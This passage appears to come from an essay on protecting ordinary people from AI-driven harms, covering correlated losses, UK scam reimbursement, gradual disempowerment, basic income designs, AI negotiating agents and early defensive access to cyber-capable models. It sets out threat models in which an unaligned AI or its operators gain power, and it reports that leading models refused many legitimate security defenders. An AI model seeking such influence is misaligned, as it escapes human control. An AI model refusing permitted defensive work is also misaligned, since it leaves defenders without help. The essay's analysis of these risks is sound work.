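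Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a single attack that would hit everyone at once and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Each person's risk and the average yearly cost of £50 million are unchanged, but the cost is now £5 billion in the year of the attack and nothing in other years. If the attack came after ten years of £50 premiums, the fund would hold £500 million and could pay each victim only £500. Saving the full £5 billion would take a century, ignoring interest, and the chance of at least one attack in that time is about 63%.

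Adding members to an insurance pool makes independent losses more predictable, since unusually good and bad luck tend to cancel out. But when one attack hits many members at once, a larger pool only has more claims to pay in the same year.

Most real risks fall between these extremes. For *n* people who each have a probability *p* of losing an amount *L*, the standard deviation of the total bill is

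*L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's losses. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Average yearly bill | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50 million | about £0.5 million |
| 0.001 | £50 million | about £16 million |
| 0.01 | £50 million | about £50 million |
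| 1 | £50 million | about £497 million |

A correlation of only 0.01 between two people's losses would be hard to notice, but it makes the typical swing as large as the average bill. Powerful AI could raise the correlation. One operator can run thousands of copies of the same agent, and a flaw in a widely used model may affect all its users on the same day. Losses are much closer to independent when a thief has to telephone victims one by one.

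Britain's reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment (APP) scams has not faced a £5 billion attack. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers lost about £350 million to these scams over Faster Payments in 2025, so such an attack would cost roughly 14 times as much. The £85,000 cap limits the size of each claim, not how many arrive at once. In the scheme's first year, most firms' reimbursement costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6% of revenue. There was no sign of sector-wide liquidity problems, although some firms worried about high-value, complex claims with unpredictable outcomes.

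A fund can pass part of its risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers, or it can rely on a government to borrow after a disaster and repay the money over many years. Britain could probably borrow £5 billion, but the pensioner's country might struggle to, especially if the same attack damaged its tax office and banks. Insurers might exclude shared losses from their policies.

Companies can also replace many workers at once. More people then need income support, while less money comes in from the wage taxes and contributions that fund it. The fund might run short even if everyone paying into it were willing to continue.

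### Giving the payer a reason to prevent the harm

Repaying a pensioner whose money was stolen does not stop the thief, and if general taxes fund the refund, her bank has no financial reason to stop him either. This is the usual objection to relying on safety nets. The best reply is to make the firms that can prevent the harm pay for the safety net, so that each claim they avoid saves them money.

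The British rules apply this idea to both the firm that sends a transfer and the firm that receives it. Criminals often receive stolen money through "mule" accounts, which belong to other people or exist only to move the money on. Before October 2024, the firms holding those accounts generally paid victims nothing. Charging them half of each reimbursable loss gave them a reason to look for mule accounts. In *The story so far*, the Payment Systems Regulator describes the shared cost as a strong incentive for both firms.

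Splitting fraud losses between two firms can also weaken their incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose a bank could stop £10 million of fraud with checks costing £8 million. The checks would be worthwhile overall, but a bank that bears only half the losses would save £5 million and might not run them. The two firms would have to cooperate, or a regulator would have to require the checks.

Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of APP scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after the reimbursement rules took effect than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Scam losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent through the system. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Firms also told the evaluators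 that the duty to reimburse had prompted or accelerated new checks.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve in the next anyway, which could explain part of the pattern. Some firms were also already planning to invest in fraud prevention before the rules came in. But fraud might have grown without the rules, partly because criminals had better AI tools, in which case the estimate is too low.

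PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) reports a rise in 2025, using data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. But those data broadly matched Frontier Economics' once the evaluators excluded investment scams and used a comparable date. UK Finance dates each case by when a bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the scam took place. Many investment scams in the 2025 count probably happened before the rules began. The evaluators could not yet judge whether investment scams themselves had fallen.

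Some criminals probably moved to payments outside the rules. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but that rise began before the rules were final.

Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more each year on checks, claims handling and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rules caused the whole increase in international scams, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the net result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still considers the overall benefit likely to be positive, because these figures exclude any growth in fraud that the rules may have prevented and the distress that victims avoided.

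The evaluation found no evidence for the common worry that refunds make people careless, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. These results are reassuring but not a strong test, because few customers knew about the policy and banks found the caution standard hard to use.

The rules don't require online platforms or telephone companies to contribute to refunds. Fraud that starts on online platforms makes up 69% of cases and 30% of losses, while fraud that starts with calls and texts makes up 12% of cases and 31% of losses. UK Finance argues in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement is not stopping fraud, and it calls for tougher duties on the largest platforms. Its members pay the refunds, so they would benefit from sharing the cost, but the figures support their point about where fraud begins.

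The British evidence therefore supports the reply within limits. A duty to repay victims led payment firms to prevent some fraud, but only the fraud they would have to pay for and could detect. A voluntary contribution to a safety net creates no such incentive. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in cash for the American trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. The amount did not depend on whether the company's products put anyone out of work. The British rules also require no payment from the developer of a model that fraudsters use to imitate a grandson's voice.

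## Would a safety net last if the people in it had lost their bargaining power?

OpenAI helped pay for the American cash trial voluntarily. A pension seems safer because the law requires the state to pay it, but that protection lasts only as long as governments keep the law in force. Some researchers argue that advanced AI would remove one of governments' main reasons for doing so. A safety net could then start out generous and shrink later, because nobody powerful would lose anything by cutting it.

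### Why those in power might stop paying

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states cannot currently run without ordinary people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers pushed states to educate their populations and extend political rights.

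In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) say they think powerful organisations look after people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state builds schools because educated workers produce more for it to tax. A software company offers free meals because its programmers could leave for a rival.

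The next step is that AI does the work instead. Drago and Laine have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job more cheaply than a person. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual improvement would be enough. Either way, less of a state's revenue would come from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work could raise:

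maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable wages shrink in response to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and workers receive 60% of all income, taxes on their work could raise at most about 46% of GDP. If workers receive 10%, the maximum falls to about 9.5%. The state might still be rich, because it could tax AI companies, but it would have much less financial reason to care whether its citizens could work.

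If people lost their bargaining power, their safety net would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI. Drago and Laine expect people without economic power to rely "at best" on benevolent charity. They add that a state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind rival states that did not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution itself shifts power to the state, which needs citizens' cooperation when they fund it but gains economic leverage over them when it hands out money that AI has earned. This could happen without anyone planning it if each ministry and company took the cheaper option.

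We can only forecast how soon the work might disappear, and states are still far from getting most of their money from companies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of only 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions after AGI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

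The final step, from losing work to relying on goodwill, is the most doubtful. Drago and Laine list votes as a reason to look after people, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Their argument works only if votes also lose their influence.

### Well paid and still dominated

Even if the payments continued and were generous, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would see a problem. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than the absence of interference, and that this slave is plainly unfree because he can do as he likes only for as long as the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, and the pensioner is in the same position if her interior ministry could freeze her pension at will. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) also treats domination as distinct from coercion and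 exploitation in its classification of the ways AI systems can wrong people.

Suppose an AI company voluntarily pays every adult in the pensioner's country £2,000 a month. She considers signing a petition against the company's contract with the police, but she worries about paying her rent and does not sign, even though nobody has threatened her. If the company had been paying £20 a month, she would probably have signed. A larger payment can therefore give the payer more power over her, unless she can save enough of it to manage if the payments stop.

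Pettit accepts some interference, such as a tax that citizens control and can contest, because it does not dominate them. On this view, a benefit should be judged by who can change it and whether recipients have a real say in the decision. He has also defended a basic income on the same grounds, since a worker with her own money can leave a bad employer. A secure payment could therefore free her from her employer's power, but if the payment is insecure, she could come under the power of whoever controls it.

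Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that possible interference reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that it is probable. If the company would almost certainly keep paying, they would say the pensioner has lost very little. But according to the argument about dependence, the company would become more likely to stop paying once it no longer needed her, so on either view she has a reason to ask what would make the company keep its promise.

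### Votes, law and habit

Governments already support many people whose work they do not need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They also describe how such an arrangement can sustain itself. Each rich citizen pays his taxes because, if he cheated, the others' taxes would fund the courts that pursued him.

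In a comment on *The UBI dystopia*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that the state pension in the United States has lasted because almost everyone expects to collect it one day and older people are too large a share of voters for politicians to make it worse. The same reader considers the disability system very bad. If that is right, pensioners' numbers and votes protect them better than sympathy protects disabled people, and neither group relies mainly on its labour.

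If AI displaced most workers, people who depended on support would be the majority, and a party that promised to cut it should lose elections. But nobody has observed a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is worth taxing. Today's transfers go to minorities in societies where most adults still work. Most pensioners have worked, and the people whose taxes support them expect to draw pensions themselves.

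Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Strikes would lose their force, and a state with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Officials might also use such systems to seize power outright. This account is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely these changes are or how fast they could happen.

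Drago and Laine accept in *The Intelligence Curse* that culture and institutions change slowly, but they argue that incentives override them in the long run. They draw their examples from the history of technology. Bronze was scarce, so in the Bronze Age a small elite with chariots and bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron later allowed states to arm much larger armies, and power spread out again. Changes of this kind can take many generations, though, and a safety net that lasted for a century would be worth having. Their argument is more worrying if AI changes the incentives within a few years, before voters can write new protections into law.

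Officials can also dominate individuals in a country that holds elections. *The UBI dystopia* describes Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which averaged each welfare recipient's earnings over the year and treated any mismatch with their reported income as a debt. Recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, in some cases with payslips from years before. Separately, employees of private job agencies could suspend payments at their own discretion, and often did so by mistake. Australia was a functioning democracy throughout, which eventually helped the victims win a settlement that the post puts at about $1.2 billion, including some $500 million in wrongly collected money. By then, years had passed and many had paid debts they did not owe. An hour's search for the post found nobody who had lost benefits because of extreme political views.

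### What happened in states that live on oil

A government with enough oil can fund itself without taxing its people much, so oil states are a partial test of what happens when a state needs its citizens less. Political scientists call them rentier states because they get their income from a resource, as a landlord does from rent.

In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test of whether oil hinders democracy. Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He also allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's own past score. States with a higher share of fuel exports were less democratic. In his main model, a state whose fuel exports equalled half its GDP scored about 1.7 points lower than a similar state with none.

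Ross tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. First, oil money can let a government keep taxes low and buy off opponents. Second, it can pay for larger security forces. Third, growth based on oil may not bring the education and specialised work that helped people elsewhere organise and make demands. All three resemble the predictions about AI.

However, his result depends on comparing oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones, which may differ in ways that have nothing to do with oil. A footnote in the same paper reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects version, which essentially compares each country with itself over time.

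Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on this weakness. Using data going back as far as 1800, they found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after about 1980, once governments had taken over the oil profits that foreign companies used to collect.

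Other work has not settled the dispute. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil income per person had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies.

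Oil income therefore does not reliably destroy democracy, and the resource curse is not an established law. There is better evidence that oil's effect depends on how democratic a state already is. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI income works the same way, it would be much safer to have strong institutions before the money arrives.

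Oil-rich dictatorships also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to earn slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers are generous when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from a state with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

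Oil is also an imperfect stand-in for AI in other ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and rulers of oil states still need people to run the state. Both facts suggest AI could have a stronger effect than oil. But competing developers can build similar AI systems and drive down the price, whereas nobody can manufacture a rival oil field. AI might then produce less of the easy profit that frees a government from depending on its taxpayers.

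### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the most encouraging case. Its government invests oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press, long before it discovered oil. It also gets only about 30% of state revenue from oil. Norwegians still work and pay tax, so their government has always needed them, and we cannot tell from Norway what would happen if it no longer did.

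In 1976, Alaska's voters changed the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982, the state has used the fund's earnings to pay nearly every resident a yearly cash dividend. The dividend has been popular, and in 1999 more than four in five voters rejected a plan to spend some of the earnings on state government.

The popularity of Alaska's dividend did not protect its amount. Oil prices fell, the state ran a large deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor. It held that the constitution protected the fund's principal, but that the dividend was ordinary spending that the legislature had to approve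 and the governor could veto.

Since then, politicians have negotiated the dividend every year instead of following the formula in state law. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, and fell to $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but because of inflation that amount bought less than a third as much in 2025. Alaskans' votes have preserved the dividend for over four decades but have not kept its size steady. A household that lived on the dividend, rather than spending it on extras such as a holiday, could not cope with those changes.

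### Who could still cancel it

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the income from AGI by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines and companies that would earn that income. Philanthropy gives people the least control. A universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to everyone, gives more, followed by a sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns investments for its citizens, and then universal basic capital, in which each person owns shares. Capital fitted with "kill switches", which owners could use to shut their machines down, gives the most. A constitutional guarantee could be added to several of these proposals.

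| Design | Who could cancel it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Legislature, ministers, benefit officials | Cut the amount, let inflation erode it, narrow the rules or suspend individuals |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Legislature or head of government; a foreign state where the fund invests | Spend the earnings on something else; freeze or tax the assets |
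| Universal basic capital | Legislature; the companies' controlling owners | Tax or seize the shares; withhold dividends or dilute small owners |
| Constitutional guarantee | A large enough majority; judges; a government that ignores them | Amend it, read it narrowly or disobey it |
| Capital with kill switches | Whoever can disable the switches or frighten their owners | Technical bypass, force or threats |

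Cash is the easiest to introduce and, after charity, the easiest to withdraw. It also depends on the state being able to tax companies that do business within its borders. A wealth fund can collect dividends wherever a company moves. This would suit the pensioner's country, which has no AI developers of its own but could buy shares in foreign ones. Buying enough of them would be difficult, though. At a 3% return after inflation, paying each person $12,000 a year requires $400,000 of investments per person, more than Norway has accumulated. A poor country would have to start early or buy shares that later rose greatly in value.

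Cancelling a safety net is more conspicuous when people own shares individually, because the government has to take something that is already theirs. A government that cuts a dividend can call it a budget decision, as Alaska's did. Trammell and Ho ask why the state should not give people cash and let them buy shares themselves. One answer is that many would save too little. Another is that concentrated ownership could give a few people undue political power, so each person who owns capital also helps to protect their neighbours. But shares may carry no vote, and a pensioner with a few voting shares could not outvote a founder. If the law let her sell her shares, a swindler could also trick her into selling.

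Kill switches come closest to replacing the strike. Workers can shut down a factory by staying at home, and owners with kill switches could shut down the machines that replaced workers. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and they warn that building such devices badly into critical infrastructure would create immense risks. Thieves and foreign armies could also try to capture a device meant to protect citizens from a government.

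Alaska's experience shows that the strength of a constitutional guarantee depends heavily on its exact wording. The 2017 case would have ended differently if the constitution had protected the payment itself, set its amount by a formula and allowed any resident to sue. Even then, residents would be paid only if the government obeyed the courts and the state had the money.

Each of these designs needs funding, and Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax. Tokens are the small chunks of text that language models process, and developers often charge by the token. At a tax rate of 10%, a developer that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply where the customer is, so a country without AI companies could collect it too. The companies that run the data centres would check the number of tokens, and auditors would inspect the model if simpler checks failed.

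A firm could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own machines, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler checks are still unsolved technical problems. They would also tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging business investment, so the two shops that replaced the pensioner with bookkeeping software would pay no tax on it. If five million people in her country each spent $20 a month on AI services, a 10% tax would raise $120 million a year, or $24 for each of them, which could supplement a pension but not replace one.

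A country's own parliament could repeal a token tax, and a foreign government could press it to do so. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, most of which American companies provide. They propose that groups of countries adopt token taxes together, and cite the European Union, which has passed technology laws despite American opposition. A small country acting alone would have much less bargaining power.

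## Can people protect themselves with AI of their own?

Someone else can always cancel the protections a pensioner relies on, so she might prefer protection she controls herself. Her own AI agent could negotiate with her insurer, screen a caller who claims to be her grandson, and question an odd letter from her clinic. How well this works depends partly on how her agent compares with the system on the other side. Anthropic has tested this using real belongings.

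Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

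Anthropic compared the prices of items that sold in more than one market. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller did, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

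People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. After seeing their results from all four markets, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Asking an agent to bargain hard had no reliable effect.

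The pilot's participants were volunteers who worked together at Anthropic, which makes both models. The completed sales were also not a random sample, so if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, Anthropic may have overstated the effect on price. Losing two dollars on a bag of ping-pong balls would also matter little to most people. The pensioner's insurer would be a tougher opponent than a colleague, because it has her records and makes money from every pound she overpays.

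Independent research also suggests that the quality of the model matters. Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated consumer purchases in 2025 and found that different models got significantly different deals for the people they represented, and that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Imas, Lee and Misra, also in 2025, found that people's instructions and backgrounds affected how well their agents did, which partly conflicts with Anthropic's result. If they are right, people who are good at instructing an agent would have a further advantage. In a marketplace simulated by Microsoft researchers the same year, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more from answering quickly than from making a better offer.

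These results compare weaker agents with stronger ones. The pensioner might otherwise face the insurer with no agent at all, so the results don't mean that she should refuse a weak one. A free assistant that spots a 15% price rise is useful even if a better one would have negotiated a lower price. The danger is that she would trust it completely and be unable to tell how much it had missed.

### When equal AI is enough

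An insurer wants to make a deal with the pensioner, but a thief needs to find only one weakness in her defences. The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending at a given level of technology. If a thief can send a thousand convincing messages for what it costs the pensioner to check one, giving her the same model will not make her safe.

The balance can change as both sides improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified example shows how. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately. Each finds any given flaw with probability *x*, and the defender fixes a share *q* of the flaws she finds. The number that the attacker can still use is

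1,000 × *x* × (1 − *q* × *x*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all she finds | Usable flaws if she fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 99% | about 10 | about 500 |

If the defender fixes every problem she finds, better AI makes her less safe at first and then much safer. If she fixes only half of them, the danger keeps growing as AI improves. Having equally capable AI therefore protects people only if they can also act on what it finds at a similar speed.

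In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general condition. The assumption is that for any strategy an "unaligned" AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, there is a corresponding strategy that a similarly sized group of humans could use to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could copy the winning strategy.

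If the assumption holds and people control 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence, even if a hostile AI controls the rest. The same reasoning can apply to a hostile operator. People with an equal share of AI could then protect themselves without anyone having to restrain the other side. Christiano explains in the comments on his post that he was assuming this for the sake of argument, and he names ways it could fail.

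The pensioner on her own doesn't meet the condition about size, because she has far fewer resources than her insurer, but thousands of its customers acting together might.

People may also fail to make good use of the AI and resources they have. The computer engineer Wei Dai objects in the same discussion that an AI that respects its user's wishes will inherit the user's mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replies that the user can tell the AI to make money and keep her in control of the money, and let it choose the business and other details. Wei Dai answers that this stretches the idea of following a person's wishes much further than Christiano's earlier work did. For the pensioner, the reply works only if she can trust her agent with decisions she could not check. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to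 an untrustworthy AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

A third difficulty arises if one side has more to lose. Wei Dai illustrates this with a game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, take turns choosing whether to press a button, pass or surrender. A player who presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both players lose. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B gets 3 points for winning and nothing otherwise. A also gets 3 points for winning, but she gets 2 points if B wins, because she most wants to avoid both of them losing.

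If A passes, B will press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A would then expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. Pressing the button herself would give her 1.8, but surrendering gives her 2, so she surrenders. A had the same button as B and moved first, but she still lost because B cared less about the damage. A hospital is in A's position when an extortionist threatens to destroy its records. Even if the hospital had an AI system as capable as his, he would still not care about the patients.

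Copying an attacker is also useless if his methods can't protect anyone. The pensioner could not recover her savings by tricking another innocent person, and even stealing from the thief would not make her clinic's records harder to destroy.

### Making defence cheaper

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack. He calls this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air to protect against pandemics, software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and correction notes that appear on a social network only when people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

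Much of the appeal of defensive technologies is political, because they can protect people without the government watching everyone. Surveillance meant to keep people safe would leave them needing protection from the government. Clean air protects people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, and strong encryption could protect their messages from the government as well as from thieves.

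The weakness of this plan is that it is slow. Fitting filters in every public building could take decades, while a new AI capability can spread in months. In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough if AI advanced very quickly, and he discussed liability and a temporary cut in the world's available compute as further measures. Many tools can also be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a thief exploit them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first.

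### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, build or maintain software that many others rely on, and they could use the model to look for flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

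Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, so it was still early. But some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

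The November figures suggest that time alone did not solve the problem. Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 possible flaws found by its models, of which it had reported 5,087 by 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of those, or about 12%. A patch protects users only once they install it, and the count does not cover installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its own human capacity to validate findings was also a bottleneck.

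VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. It compares those fixes with all 37,966 candidate flaws, which is a little unfair because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the candidates. Its complaint about wasted work is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor.

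VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It may be, but it may also mean that defenders' head start worked. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written in the programme's early months, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. There is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but outsiders then have to take the company's word for how serious it is.

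Anthropic has since put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, including patching, according to TNW (2026). The credits pay for AI use, but a person still has to approve each change.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, offers vetted defenders two levels of access. The lower level removes some safeguards from OpenAI's general models, and the higher one provides models trained for security work (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and declare that their work is authorised. The company's figures for repairs are much better than Anthropic's. By June, OpenAI had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed.

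Those are OpenAI's own numbers, and they may largely reflect who was doing the repairs. Anthropic saw a similar difference. Businesses using one of its public models on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was mainly because they didn't have to go through volunteers. Early access seems to work best for organisations that have staff, control their own software and can install a fix the same day.

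A hacking contest offers outside evidence that defenders sometimes fix flaws before attackers can use them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that had been found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams due to attack Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that several had relied on that flaw, though they may have withdrawn for other reasons.

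### How long the head start lasts

Suppose that defenders learn of a flaw, have a patch ready at once, and install it on half of the remaining unprotected systems every six months. After *t* months, the share of systems protected is

1 − 2^(−*t*/6).

A four-month head start would protect about 37% of systems. Seven months would protect about 55%, leaving nearly half still open when attackers got a similar model.

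| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Protected after four months | Protected after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 37% | 55% |
| Two months | 75% | 91% |
| One month | 94% | 99% |

Faster patching helps more than three extra months of secrecy. The example also optimistically assumes that the patch is written instantly. If writing it took three months, a four-month head start would leave one month to install it, and only 11% of systems would be safe. The systems patched last would probably not be a random sample, since a large bank patches within days, whereas the pensioner's clinic may wait for a contractor who visits twice a year.

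The head start ends when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, or sooner if attackers steal or build one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. At the slow patching rate above, a three-month lag would give defenders time to protect 29% of systems, and a 22-month lag would give them time to protect 92%.

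Neither estimate shows how much time defenders have now. Both predate the Mythos models, and an average over many tasks may be a poor guide to one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers. The lag starts at a closed model's public release, so defenders have more time if they get the model before then. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

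### Who should get the strongest models?

Restricting access keeps a dangerous model from many attackers, but it also leaves out most defenders. In OpenAI's own test, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the lower level of Daybreak access. These requests included ways to bypass logins, so refusing them stops thieves too. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models. A technician at the pensioner's clinic would probably have to apply for special access, and an American company would decide whether to give it.

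If the model were published, the technician would not have to make that application. The clinic, or more realistically her country's health service, could run its own copy, adapt it to local software and keep patients' records in the country. No company could refuse it access or raise the price. The health service would still need enough computers and skilled staff, which many poorer countries lack.

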